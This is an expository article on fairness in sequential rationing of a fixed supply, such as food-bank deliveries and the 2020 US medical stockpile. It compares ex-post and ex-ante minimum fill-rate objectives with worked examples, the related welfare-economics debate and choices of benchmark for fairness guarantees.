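# Ex-post and ex-ante fairness guarantees in the sequential rationing of a fixed supply

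## What is the planner's problem?

In sequential rationing, a planner divides a fixed supply of a divisible good, such as food or medical supplies, among claimants who come forward one at a time. The planner learns each claimant's need only when they meet, and must then set that claimant's share immediately and permanently. Giving too much early on may leave nothing for later claimants, while giving too little may leave stock unused after people who needed it have gone short. The problem is studied in operations research, using a fairness criterion from welfare economics. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz gave it its general form in *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021), and *Management Science* published the final version in 2023.

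### The model

The planner rations a supply, scaled to 1, among n agents that arrive in a fixed order. An agent can be any unit that makes a claim, such as a state, a pantry or a town. When agent i arrives, the planner observes its demand dᵢ ≥ 0 and picks an allocation xᵢ between 0 and the smaller of dᵢ and the remaining supply sᵢ. The supply left for the next agent is sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ − xᵢ.

Agent i's fill rate is xᵢ/dᵢ, the share of the agent's demand that the planner meets, and it runs from 0 to 1. If an agent turns out to need nothing, the ratio is 0/0, and the fill rate is 1 by convention. Any lower value would make an agent with no need look badly served.

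Before the first agent arrives, the planner does not know the demands but does know their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible sequence. Manshadi and colleagues put no restriction on that distribution, which makes their model more general than earlier ones. A large first demand may raise the probability of large demands later, lower it, or leave it unchanged. A policy is a rule that sets each agent's allocation based on the demands seen so far and the remaining supply. It can use any such pattern in the distribution, but not the actual values of future demands.

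Supply scarcity, written µ, is the expected total demand divided by the supply. With the supply scaled to 1, µ equals the expected total demand. At µ = 0.5 the agents need half the supply on average, and at µ = 2 they need twice the supply. Because µ depends only on average demand, it does not show how much total demand can vary from one occasion to the next.

The model assumes that the stock never grows, that each agent gets one allocation, and that agents cannot choose when to arrive or overstate their needs. Manshadi and colleagues defend the first two assumptions by pointing to the time scale of emergencies, since a pandemic wave may last a few weeks, while rebuilding a national stock of ventilators can take months. They defend ruling out overstatement by arguing that in a pandemic or a natural disaster, need has external causes, officials can verify it, and the law punishes false claims.

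### Pantry trucks and the federal stockpile

The fill-rate version of the problem began with food banks. In *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations*, Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014) observed that a policy designed for profit may serve customers very unequally. They proposed that a nonprofit should maximise the expected lowest fill rate among its customers. For a given order of visits and continuous demand distributions, they found the structure of the best policy by dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. They then used that structure to build a heuristic for discrete demands. Their demands are independent, so one customer's need carries no information about the next customer's.

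*Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes such an operation at the Food Bank for the Southern Tier of New York. Every day a truck takes food to soup kitchens and pantries. At each site the operator sees the demand, decides how much to unload and drives on. All of the day's demands may exist before the truck leaves the depot, but the operator learns them one stop at a time, so the planner's problem is the same as if they arose one after another.

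In an illustrative example from Ansari's *Making Food Distributions More Equitable*, a truck on such a route sets out with 20,000 items for five pantries. Under a simple proportional rule, it leaves 7,000, 3,400, 2,400, 3,700 and 2,500 items at the successive stops. The third and fourth pantries go short, yet the truck returns with 1,000 items because later demand was lower than expected. Ansari's adjusted plan delivers 300 fewer items in total to the first two pantries and 1,300 more to the third and fourth, and the truck returns empty. Manshadi and colleagues define waste as supply that the planner still holds at the end although some agent could have used it. Under the proportional rule, that is 1,000 of the 20,000 items, or 5%.

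The other standard case is the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of medical supplies, in the spring of 2020. States asked for masks and ventilators at different times as COVID-19 spread, and nobody knew how large the later requests would be. The table shows how many N95 masks three states had requested and received by the second half of March, according to ProPublica's *Here's Why Florida Got All the Emergency Medical Supplies It Requested*. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

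| State | Population | Masks requested | Masks received | Fill rate | Masks per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 21 million | 180,000 | 180,000 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| New Jersey | 9 million | 2.9 million | 85,000 | 0.03 | 9.4 |
| Oregon | 4 million | 400,000 | 40,000 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The three states received about the same amount per resident, but Florida got everything it requested and New Jersey almost nothing. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which managed the stockpile, was distributing a quarter of it by population and another quarter to the states with the worst outbreaks, and was holding half in reserve. HHS soon drew on the reserve as well, and by early April about 90% of the protective equipment had gone to state and local governments, as Biesecker (2020) reported in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*.

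The government handled ventilators differently. *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020), a 1 April advisory from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, limited shipments to what a state needed to sustain life over the next 72 hours. Four days later, FEMA's *Daily Briefing Points* (2020) listed 4,400 ventilators delivered to New York, 850 to New Jersey and 60 to Alaska, with about 9,800 still available to the federal government. Under the 72-hour rule, the agency could meet urgent need in one state and still keep ventilators for states that had not yet peaked, which is the balance the model describes.

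The stockpile fits some of the model's assumptions better than others. The fixed supply is realistic, because Biesecker found that the bulk mask orders placed in March would bring no large deliveries until the end of April, after the projected peak. The assumption of a single allocation is less realistic, since Florida made a second request, for 2 million masks, within days of receiving its first allocation. Requests are also a poor measure of need. States had started with different stocks, there was too little testing to show where the virus was, and every state had reason to ask for a lot. Demand in the model means real need, so the fill rates in the table are only as reliable as the requests used to calculate them.

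### Why shares and not amounts

In the mask example, the planner also has to decide what to equalise. As Manshadi and colleagues read them, Sinclair and colleagues would give agents equal amounts where possible, even when their needs differ. If the supply is 1 and two sites need 0.4 and 1.2, equal amounts would give the first site its full 0.4, since it can use no more, and the second the remaining 0.6, half of what it needs. Equal fill rates would give both sites 62.5% of their need, or 0.25 and 0.75.

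If each agent is one person, equal amounts have a natural appeal. But an agent in these applications usually stands for a group, and a site that needs three times as much will often have about three times as many people in the queue. Equal fill rates then give each person roughly equal help, whereas equal amounts would give each person at the larger site less. When shares depend on need, however, an agent gains by exaggerating its need, a known weakness of proportional allocation in supply chains. The assumption that officials can verify demand is therefore important.

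### First come, first served

The simplest policy meets each demand in full until the stock is gone. The total it hands out is the smaller of the supply and the total demand, and no policy can hand out more. If the planner's only aim were to hand out as much as possible, this policy would solve the problem without any forecasts.

Its defect is that agents who come late can get nothing. If three agents each need 0.6, the first gets 0.6, the second gets the remaining 0.4, and the third gets nothing, only because it comes last. Their fill rates are 1, 2/3 and 0. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) still uses this as the standard example of a policy that can be fully efficient but very unfair to those who come late. Iravani also co-wrote the 2014 food bank paper, and the model has changed little since then. Both papers also cover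 the order in which the planner should visit the customers, but that question doesn't arise here because the agents arrive in a fixed order.

### When the planner knows the demands

If the planner knew every demand in advance, the highest possible minimum fill rate would be min(1, 1/D), where D is total demand. The planner would achieve it by giving every agent that fill rate.

Suppose the lowest fill rate is m. Every agent then receives at least m times its demand, so the planner hands out at least mD in total. The supply is 1, so m cannot exceed 1/D. It also cannot exceed 1, because nobody receives more than they need. Giving each agent min(1, 1/D) of its demand reaches this limit without exceeding the supply. When D is greater than 1, this is the only optimal allocation, because giving any agent more than 1/D of its demand would leave another with less than 1/D.

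For the three agents with demands of 0.6, D is 1.8 and everyone gets a fill rate of 5/9. A planner can carry this out one agent at a time. The first agent receives 1/3, which leaves 2/3 of the stock for a remaining demand of 1.2, again a ratio of 5/9. In general, if each agent receives a fraction of its demand equal to the ratio of remaining supply to remaining demand, that ratio stays constant. So at each stop the planner needs only the current demand and the sum of later demands, and when demands are known, the order of arrival doesn't affect what any agent receives.

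### Why maximise the minimum

The known-demand case also explains the choice of objective. Manshadi and colleagues trace the idea of maximising the lowest fill rate to classic welfare economics. They call it Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare, and they value it because it covers both equity and efficiency with a single number.

Two simpler objectives each capture only half of what the planner wants. First come, first served maximizes the total amount handed out, so a planner who cared only about the total would accept it even though the third agent gets nothing. Gao and colleagues measure unfairness by the gap between the highest and lowest fill rates, which is zero if every fill rate is 5/9, but also if every fill rate is 0.1 and the rest of the stock stays in the warehouse. The lowest fill rate is 0 under first come, first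 served and 0.1 in the warehouse example. To raise it to 5/9, the planner has to hand out all of the stock and spread it evenly.

When demand is uncertain, the planner has less reason to use up the supply. Suppose an early agent has received a fill rate of 0.5 and the remaining demands turn out to be small. The minimum fill rate is 0.5 whether the planner fills those demands completely or only halfway, so handing over the leftover supply doesn't improve the objective. Any sensible planner would hand it over anyway, and Manshadi and colleagues report waste separately when they simulate policies. The planner must also choose between averaging the worst fill rate over all outcomes and comparing each agent's average fill rate, a choice that doesn't arise when demand is known.

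### Two towns

A small example shows most of the effects of uncertainty. Town 1 needs 4/3 of the supply for certain. Town 2 needs either 4/3 of the supply or nothing, each with probability 1/2, and the planner learns which only after settling Town 1's share. This is the two-agent case of a construction by Manshadi and colleagues, who compare it to a relief agency's position when a hurricane has hit one town and may either move on to the next or turn back out to sea.

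Total demand is 8/3 if the storm carries on and 4/3 if it veers away, so the average is µ = 2. The stock is too small in both cases. Town 1's demand is the same in both, so the planner learns nothing about Town 2 from seeing it.

The only remaining decision is the amount x, between 0 and 1, to give Town 1. Town 1's fill rate is x divided by 4/3, or 3x/4. If the storm reaches Town 2, the planner has no reason to hold anything back and gives it the remaining 1 − x, for a fill rate of 3(1 − x)/4. If the storm turns away, Town 2 needs nothing, its fill rate is 1 by convention, and the supply saved for it goes unused.

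## What does it mean to be fair ex post or ex ante?

Each choice of x gives the two towns one pair of fill rates if the storm carries on and another if it veers away. To compare choices of x, the planner has to reduce these pairs to a single number by taking the lower fill rate and averaging over the weather. The result depends on which step comes first.

Suppose the planner finds the lowest fill rate in each outcome and then averages over outcomes. The result is the ex-post minimum fill rate, or ex-post score:

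E[ min( x₁/d₁, …, xₙ/dₙ ) ]

If the planner first averages each agent's fill rate over outcomes and then picks the lowest of these averages, the result is the ex-ante minimum fill rate, or ex-ante score:

min( E[x₁/d₁], …, E[xₙ/dₙ] )

E stands for the average over all demand sequences, weighted by their probabilities, and over any random choices the policy makes. The names come from welfare economics, where an economist can consider people's preferences before uncertainty resolves (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post) (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). The label "ex post" can mislead, because the planner computes both scores in advance and both are averages, so a high ex-post score does not guarantee anything about a particular outcome.

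Manshadi and colleagues state their guarantees after dividing both scores by the same benchmark, which does not change how policies rank for a given demand distribution.

### Why the ex-post score is never the higher one

In any outcome, the lowest fill rate is at most every agent's fill rate. Averaging over outcomes preserves this inequality, so the ex-post score is at most E[xⱼ/dⱼ] for every agent j. The ex-ante score is the lowest of these expected fill rates, so the ex-post score never exceeds it, under any policy and any demand distribution.

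The proof also shows that the two scores are equal only when one agent is worst off, perhaps tied with others, on every path (every full sequence of demands) that has positive probability. Let j be the agent with the lowest expected fill rate. If the scores are equal, the gap between j's fill rate and the lowest fill rate on the path averages to zero. The gap is never negative, so it must be zero on every path that has positive probability. If the ex-ante score is strictly higher, no single agent is worst off on all of these paths.

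Manshadi and colleagues use this to argue that, among policies with the same ex-post score, a planner should prefer one with a higher ex-ante score because it has less systematic bias against one agent, such as whoever comes last. But the two scores can also be equal without bias, as when demands are known and everyone gets the same fill rate.

### A coin toss and an even split

Suppose two claimants each need the entire supply, and the planner tosses a fair coin and gives everything to the winner. Each claimant has an expected fill rate of 1/2, so the ex-ante score is 1/2. But one claimant always gets nothing, so the ex-post score is 0. An even split gives each claimant a fill rate of 1/2 for certain, so both scores are 1/2.

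A planner rationing a divisible good never needs to randomise. Replacing each random allocation with its average, given the demands seen so far, leaves every agent's expected fill rate unchanged, keeps the total within the supply, and cannot reduce the expected lowest fill rate. Manshadi and colleagues therefore lose nothing by considering only deterministic policies.

Luck can still affect outcomes through demand. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) study a related allocation problem in *Fair Prophets*. They explain that under an ex-ante objective, a bad result for one agent on one path can average out against a good result on another, whereas an ex-post objective requires balance within each path.

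### Scores for the two towns

The two-town example shows both effects. Town 1's expected fill rate is 3x/4. Town 2's fill rate is either 3(1 − x)/4 or 1, with an average of 7/8 − 3x/8.

| Share given to Town 1 | Town 1's fill rate | Town 2's fill rate if the storm arrives | Town 2's expected fill rate | Ex-post score | Ex-ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 7/9 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 3/8 | 7/12 |
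| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 11/16 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The ex-post score is the same in every row. When x is at least 1/2, Town 2 is worst off if the storm arrives and Town 1 is worst off if it turns away. The lowest fill rates in these two cases, 3(1 − x)/4 and 3x/4, add up to 3/4, so the score, which is their average, is 3/8. Below x = 1/2, Town 1 is worst off in both cases and the score drops to 3x/4.

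Giving everything to Town 1 leaves an even chance that Town 2 gets no help, while giving Town 1 half guarantees both towns a fill rate of at least 3/8. The two choices have the same ex-post score because the score is an average. A planner who cared about the guarantee would have to add something to the objective, such as a penalty for very low fill rates.

The ex-ante score does differ between the rows. It is the smaller of 3x/4, which rises with x, and 7/8 − 3x/8, which falls with x. The two are equal at x = 7/9, where both towns expect 7/12, and every other allocation scores lower. The ex-post score is also at its maximum there. But if the storm arrives, Town 2 gets only a sixth of what it needs.

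### The dispute in welfare economics

Economists debated whether to aggregate utilities before or after taking expectations long before anyone applied the question to food trucks. The order does not matter to a planner who adds up everyone's utility, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations. It can matter when the planner cares about how utility is distributed.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, traces the conflict between ex-ante and ex-post fairness to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a planner maximises expected social welfare and respects any preference that everyone shares over risky prospects, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A weighted sum does not account for how equally people fare, so anyone who wants to give the worst-off priority must give up one of Harsanyi's two conditions. Ex-ante egalitarians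 compare people's expected utilities and give up maximising expected social welfare. Ex-post egalitarians still maximise expected social welfare, but sometimes reject a gamble that everyone would accept.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for considering chances. A planner can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide between Ann and Bob. Either way, one of them gets the prize and the other gets nothing, so a planner who looks only at final distributions has no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a chance. In terms of fill rates, giving Ann the prize scores 0 both ex ante and ex post, while the coin toss raises the ex-ante score to 1/2 and leaves the ex-post score at 0.

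One objection is that a planner who wants equal chances would have to keep tossing the coin forever, because once it comes up heads, Ann is certain to win and the chances are unequal again. Fleurbaey reports that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered this in 1992 by arguing that the planner should compute expected utilities at one relevant moment and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. Bob has had his chance, so a second toss would add nothing. The ex-ante score in sequential rationing already works like this, because the planner computes it once, before the first agent arrives.

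In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) pointed out that a social welfare function does not settle a decision until someone also specifies when to measure people's welfare. He did not side with either camp, and compared the choice to the debate over whether to judge a society by the incomes people actually have or by the opportunities they had. The two-town table is an example of his timing effect. The same Rawlsian concern for the worst-off selects x = 7/9 when applied to expected fill rates, but makes every x from 1/2 to 1 equally good when applied to final ones.

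Fleurbaey's case against the ex-ante view rests on an example about climate change. In one scenario the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution is much worse than if the climate had not changed. But nobody's expected welfare has fallen, so an ex-ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless even though the outcome is certain to be bad.

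The same thing happens with fill rates. Suppose a planner gives two claimants 0.4 each and lets the remaining fifth of the supply spoil. This split scores 0.4 on both measures, so the coin toss is better on the ex-ante measure, where it scores 1/2. But the lowest fill rate is always 0 after the coin toss and 0.4 under the split. Fleurbaey argues that the planner should choose an option that leads to a better final situation in every possible case. An adviser who shared the planner's values and knew the future would recommend that option whatever the future was, so the planner already knows the advice.

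A defender of Diamond can reply that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from losing by decree, so comparing final situations leaves something out. Fleurbaey answers that the utilities should then include the value of having had a chance. This is reasonable for abstract utilities, but a fill rate is just x/d and cannot include that value. A planner who uses fill rates and cares about chances has to account for them in how the fill rates are averaged.

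The usual ex-post criterion applies a concave function to each person's utility, adds up the results and takes the expected value. This makes the planner more cautious about risk than the people themselves, even when everyone shares the same fate and no inequality can arise. Fleurbaey sees no justification for overruling them in that case. He proposes instead taking the expected value of the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it.

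The ex-post minimum fill rate has this form because, for a planner who ranks distributions by their lowest value, the equally distributed equivalent is that value. If two towns will both get a fill rate of 0.2 or both get 0.8, with equal odds, the ex-post score is 0.5, which is also each town's expected fill rate. The criterion is therefore risk-neutral when all agents get the same fill rate, and Fleurbaey's complaint about excessive caution does not apply.

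#### Combining the two

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argued that a good measure must account for both views. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, set out the example behind this argument, in which two people face two equally likely states of the world and a planner chooses among three policies. The table gives each policy's score on the two minimum-based measures.

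| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Ex-post score | Ex-ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair gamble | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fixed winner | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many people would rank the shared fate above the fair gamble, and the fair gamble above the fixed winner. Neither score alone produces this ranking, because the ex-post score ties the gamble with the fixed winner and the ex-ante score ties it with the shared fate. Averaging the two scores does, giving 1/2 for the shared fate, 1/4 for the gamble and 0 for the fixed winner. Ben-Porath and his co-authors proposed this kind of average using the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, in place of the minimum.

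Gajdos and Maurin went further and proved that, under a few axioms, any acceptable measure must lie strictly between the pure ex-ante and pure ex-post evaluations whenever those two differ. Their theorem does not directly cover fill-rate minimums, because one axiom requires that a gain to anyone, with no loss to anyone else, counts as an improvement, and the lowest fill rate does not change when a better-served agent gets more. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the planner must mix the two scores, but the example is still a good reason to look at both.

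Fleurbaey objects that mixing the two approaches combines their drawbacks. In the coin toss, for example, averaging the ex-ante and ex-post scores gives 1/4. The toss therefore beats a split that gives each claimant 0.2 and wastes the rest, even though the lowest fill rate after the toss is always 0. Any positive weight on the ex-ante score allows such a case. Whether that is a defect depends on how much a fair chance is worth to someone who loses, which cannot be settled from the axioms.

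### The forward objective

Fleurbaey admits that his approach has a practical drawback. Under most criteria that judge the whole population together, the best policy for people alive today can depend on how well past generations lived. Sequential rationing has a small version of this problem. A planner who maximises the ex-post score has to remember the lowest fill rate so far, because the final minimum cannot exceed it. Suppose the first agent received 0.3 of its need, the planner has a supply of 1 left, and two more agents will each need 1. Any split that gives both of them at least 0.3 produces the same score, so 0.3 and 0.7 is as good as 0.5 and 0.5.

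The forward objective removes the memory. It is a recursive score that the planner computes backwards from the last agent, comparing each agent's fill rate only with the score of those still to come. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, which they trace to the 2014 food bank paper, the last agent's score is its fill rate, Zₙ = xₙ/dₙ. For every earlier agent,

Zᵢ = E[ min( xᵢ/dᵢ, Zᵢ₊₁ ) ],

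where the average is over the next agent's demand, and the overall score is the average of Z₁. A planner who maximises Zᵢ at each stop gives the two remaining agents in the example 0.5 each, whatever the first one got. The planner can correct for an early mistake but no longer tries to hold later agents to the same standard as earlier ones.

*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) moves the average inside the minimum, with Vₙ = xₙ/dₙ and Vᵢ = min( xᵢ/dᵢ, E[Vᵢ₊₁] ). This changes the score in the two-town example. With two agents, the version from Gao and colleagues equals the ex-post score, which is 3/8 for every x from 1/2 to 1. The version from Salamat and colleagues is the smaller of Town 1's fill rate and Town 2's expected fill rate. Since Town 1's demand is certain, this equals the ex-ante score,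 which peaks at 7/12 when x = 7/9.

For any fixed policy, both versions lie between the ex-post and ex-ante scores. Gao and colleagues prove that their version is never below the ex-post score. Salamat and colleagues' version is at least as high as Gao and colleagues' version, because moving an average inside a minimum never lowers the result. Salamat and colleagues' version cannot exceed the ex-ante score, because Vᵢ is at most agent i's own fill rate and at most the expected value of Vᵢ₊₁, so the overall score is at most every agent's expected fill rate.

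### One emergency or a weekly round

Manshadi and colleagues concentrate on the ex-post score because a pandemic or a hurricane happens once, so the states or towns involved see a single outcome. A policy that is fair on average may be unfair in every outcome, as the coin toss is. Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel make the same distinction between a single run and repeated runs in *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies*. They argue that when allocations repeat, maximising the ex-post score can make the planner too cautious and keep fill rates lower than they could be.

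For a food truck with a weekly route, the ex-ante score reflects long-run averages. If demand follows the same distribution every week and is roughly independent between weeks, each pantry's average fill rate over a year will be close to its expected fill rate. Gao and colleagues recommend the ex-ante view for this setting because the sites have a long relationship with the food bank and care about average access. They recommend optimising the forward objective, which in their simulations brings average fill rates closer together but makes fill rates within each run somewhat less equal.

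I find the argument for disasters weaker than it looks.

The agents see only one outcome, which is a good reason to look at the worst fill rate within each outcome. But this doesn't justify averaging those worst fill rates across outcomes, since nobody experiences that average either. A relief agency that will face one hurricane could just as well maximise the lowest fill rate it can guarantee, which in the two-town example means x = 1/2.

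The case for the ex-ante score in weekly service also has a weakness, because it assumes that a good week makes up for a bad one. That is plausible for a pantry that can store tinned food, but less so for a household that went without dinner. If a bad week does lasting harm, the ex-post score, which averages each week's lowest fill rate over all weeks, is more informative. Correlation between weeks is a further problem, because a pantry that does badly all winter may wait a long time for its average to recover.

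### Agents who often need nothing

By convention, an agent with no demand has a fill rate of 1. This does not affect the ex-post score, because a fill rate of 1 can never lower the minimum, so the score is in effect the minimum over the agents with demand. The convention does change the ex-ante score, because the 1 enters the agent's average.

When the planner gives everything to Town 1, Town 2 never receives anything, yet its expected fill rate is 1/2 because its fill rate counts as 1 on days when the storm misses it. An agent that needs help one time in ten has an expected fill rate of at least 0.9 even if the planner always turns it away. A planner who maximises the ex-ante score will therefore give such an agent low priority when it does need help. This is why Town 2 gets only 1/6 of its need at the ex-ante optimum, while Town 1 gets 7/12.

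One alternative is to weight by demand, dividing an agent's expected allocation by its expected need. Town 2 has an expected allocation of (1 − x)/2 and an expected need of 2/3, so its ratio is 3(1 − x)/4. Town 1's ratio is still 3x/4.

| Share given to Town 1 | Ex-ante score | Lowest demand-weighted fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 7/9 | 7/12 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

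The even split is the worst of the four on the ex-ante score and the best when the score is weighted by demand. Both rankings are defensible. If the planner cares about how often a town has unmet needs, Town 2 is better off than Town 1, because half the time it has none. But Diamond's argument was about the chances that the planner gives people, and Town 2's good average comes from the weather. If the planner cares about how it treats a town that asks for help, the days without a storm should not count.

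The difficulty remains even when demand is always strictly positive, as Gao and colleagues assume, or is zero with probability zero, as under the continuous distributions that Salamat and colleagues use. A very small demand has almost the same effect as zero demand, because the planner can meet it in full with almost none of the supply. Consider a pantry that needs 1 crate in half of all weeks and 100 crates in the other half. If the planner fills the small orders and ignores the large ones, the pantry's expected fill rate is 1/2, but it receives less than 1% of the food it needs.

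## What should a fairness score be divided by?

The highest ex-post score that any policy can reach in the two-town example is 3/8, or 0.375. This score alone does not show how well the planner has done. A planner who knows in advance that two towns will need 8/3 of the supply between them also scores 0.375 by giving both the same fill rate, and that planner is limited only by supply. In the two-town example, the planner also lacks information, because the storm may turn away, and the raw score does not show how much each shortage lowers it.

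The usual remedy is to divide the score by a reference value. A planner learns something different from each of the three natural candidates.

### Three denominators

The **hindsight optimum** for the ex-post score is E[min(1, 1/D)], the average fill rate that an allocator who knew total demand D in advance could give everyone. For the two towns, that fill rate is 3/8 if the storm arrives and 3/4 if it turns away, so the hindsight optimum is 0.5625, and the best ex-post score is two thirds of it. If a planner scores 75% of the hindsight optimum, perfect forecasts, used perfectly, would raise the score by a third. We cannot tell from this ratio whether a better policy could achieve part of that gain without the forecasts.

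The **optimal online policy** makes the best possible use of the information the planner has. A ratio of 0.75 to this benchmark means that another rule would score a third higher with the same forecasts, so the shortfall is due to the planner's rule. A ratio of 1 means that no rule could do better without more information, but the fill rates may still be very low.

The **deterministic benchmark** is min(1, 1/µ), the fill rate everyone could get if total demand were certain to equal its mean. A ratio of 0.75 means the expected lowest fill rate is three quarters of this benchmark. The planner needs only µ to convert the ratio back into a fill rate, so at µ = 2 a ratio of 0.75 is a fill rate of 0.375. But the ratio does not show how much improvement is possible.

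| Denominator | Value for the two towns | Best ex-post score as a ratio | What the planner must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | 0.5625 | 0.67 | The distribution of total demand |
| Optimal online policy | 0.375 | 1 | The joint distribution of all demands |
| Deterministic benchmark | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average total demand |

For the two towns, the ratio to the deterministic benchmark is a product of three parts, 0.75 = 1 × 2/3 × 9/8. The 1 is the quality of the policy, which is already the best available. The 2/3 is the cost of not knowing the weather. The 9/8 is the hindsight optimum divided by the deterministic benchmark, and it differs from 1 only because total demand varies. (A planner can also subtract instead of dividing, which gives an additive gap to hindsight of 0.1875.)

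### Scores above the deterministic benchmark

The factor of 9/8 shows that a policy can exceed the deterministic benchmark. This also happens in a simpler case with one agent, whose demand is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Scarcity is 2, so the benchmark is 0.5. If the planner offers the agent the whole supply, the fill rate is 1 when demand is 0 and 1/4 when demand is 4. The average is 0.625, which is 1.25 times the benchmark. The hindsight optimum is also 0.625, because with a single agent there is no later demand to foresee.

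The excess can be much larger when need is rare and extreme. If the agent needs 200 times the supply with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, µ is still 2, but the score is about 0.99 and the ratio is 1.98. When the agent does need something, it gets 0.5% of what it needs.

Variation in demand can also push the best achievable score below the benchmark. If demand is 0 or 2 with equal probability, µ is 1 and the benchmark is 1, yet even an allocator with hindsight scores only 0.75. A fill rate cannot rise above 1, so the surplus when demand is 0 cannot offset the shortage when demand is 2. Once demand exceeds supply, however, each further unit of demand lowers the fill rate by less than the unit before, so variation in that range raises the average.

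Which effect is larger depends on scarcity. When µ is at most 1, the benchmark is 1, and no score can exceed it. When µ is 2 or more, the hindsight optimum is never below the benchmark, which can be shown with the tangent to the curve 1/D at D = µ. This line equals 2/µ at D = 0, which is at most 1, and slopes down from there, so it never rises above min(1, 1/D). The average of min(1, 1/D) is therefore at least the line's average, which is 1/µ. When µ is between 1 and 2, either the hindsight optimum or the benchmark can be larger. Manshadi and colleagues call the benchmark a normalization factor and warn that it is not an upper bound on what a policy can achieve.

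A planner who cannot foresee the weather can achieve an ex-ante score of at best 7/12 for the two towns, which is about 1.17 times the benchmark. The hindsight optimum is also different for this score. An allocator who knew the weather would give Town 1 the whole supply if the storm turned away and two thirds of it if the storm arrived. Both towns would then have an expected fill rate of 5/8, so the planner's 7/12 is 14/15 of the hindsight optimum.

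Ma, MacRury and Stein (2025), in *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing*, wanted guarantees relative to the best possible policy, which the deterministic benchmark cannot provide. For the ex-ante score, they instead compute a true upper bound. For each agent separately, they find the least average supply that would give it an expected fill rate of β. Serving the agent only when its demand is low uses the least supply, because each unit then raises the fill rate by more. The bound is the highest β at which these averages sum to no more than the available supply. Any real policy stays within the supply on every path, and therefore on average, so no policy can beat the bound, with or without forecasts.

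In the two-town example, Town 1 needs an average of 4β/3. Town 2 already has an expected fill rate of 1/2 from the days without a storm, so it needs only 4(β − 1/2)/3. The two amounts add up to 1 at β = 5/8, which equals the hindsight optimum in this example. The method is less general because Ma and colleagues assume independent demands. They accept that the deterministic benchmark is justified where demands are correlated, which is the case Manshadi and colleagues aim to cover.

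### The definition of a fairness guarantee

A ratio for one demand distribution doesn't help a planner who wants a rule that can be trusted in general. Manshadi and colleagues therefore define a guarantee over all distributions. A policy has an ex-post fairness guarantee of κ(µ, n) if, for every scarcity µ and number of agents n,

inf over F of [ ex-post score under F ] / min(1, 1/µ) ≥ κ(µ, n),

where F ranges over every joint demand distribution with n agents and expected total demand µ. The infimum is the greatest lower bound. A minimum might not exist, because a sequence of distributions can push the ratio towards a value that none of them reaches. The ex-ante guarantee has the same form, with the ex-ante score on top.

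The planner first commits to a rule. An imaginary opponent, called nature, then chooses the distribution on which that rule does worst. The planner learns the distribution, and the rule may use it. Demands arrive at random, and the score averages over all possible outcomes. Because nature chooses the distribution before any demand arrives, it cannot adjust later demands to exploit an early allocation. The guarantee holds only if the distribution the planner uses is the true one.

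Because the planner knows the distribution, one bad distribution can limit what every policy guarantees. In the two-town example, where n = 2 and µ = 2, the best ex-post ratio is 0.75, so no policy can guarantee an ex-post ratio above 0.75 at those values. The example's ex-ante ratio of 1.17 sets no useful limit, since a distribution with fixed demands already rules out an ex-ante guarantee above 1.

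The definition also removes most of the trouble with a benchmark that policies can exceed. Because µ is fixed inside the infimum, the denominator is constant, and the worst distribution for the ratio is also the worst for the raw score. With the hindsight optimum as the denominator, a distribution could also lower the ratio by making foresight more valuable. Suppose Town 1 needs 20/19 of the supply for certain, and Town 2 needs 30/19 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so that scarcity is again 2.

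| Demand distribution | Best ex-post score | Ratio to deterministic benchmark | Ratio to hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two towns | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| Altered two towns | 0.380 | 0.76 | 0.625 |

The planner does slightly better in the altered example, but an allocator with hindsight gains more, so which distribution looks worse depends on the denominator. This effect can grow without limit as the number of agents increases, and no policy can guarantee a fixed share of the hindsight optimum. Manshadi and colleagues therefore do not divide by it.

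I think their choice is right for stating guarantees but poor for judging a single allocation. For example, if a relief agency reported 1.25 times the benchmark after a season of rare, extreme demand, readers would learn very little about its decisions.

### Computing the optimal online policy

The optimal online policy would be the obvious standard for judging decisions if planners could compute it. Lien and colleagues wrote a dynamic program that assumes independent demands, and Manshadi and colleagues wrote one that allows any correlation between demands.

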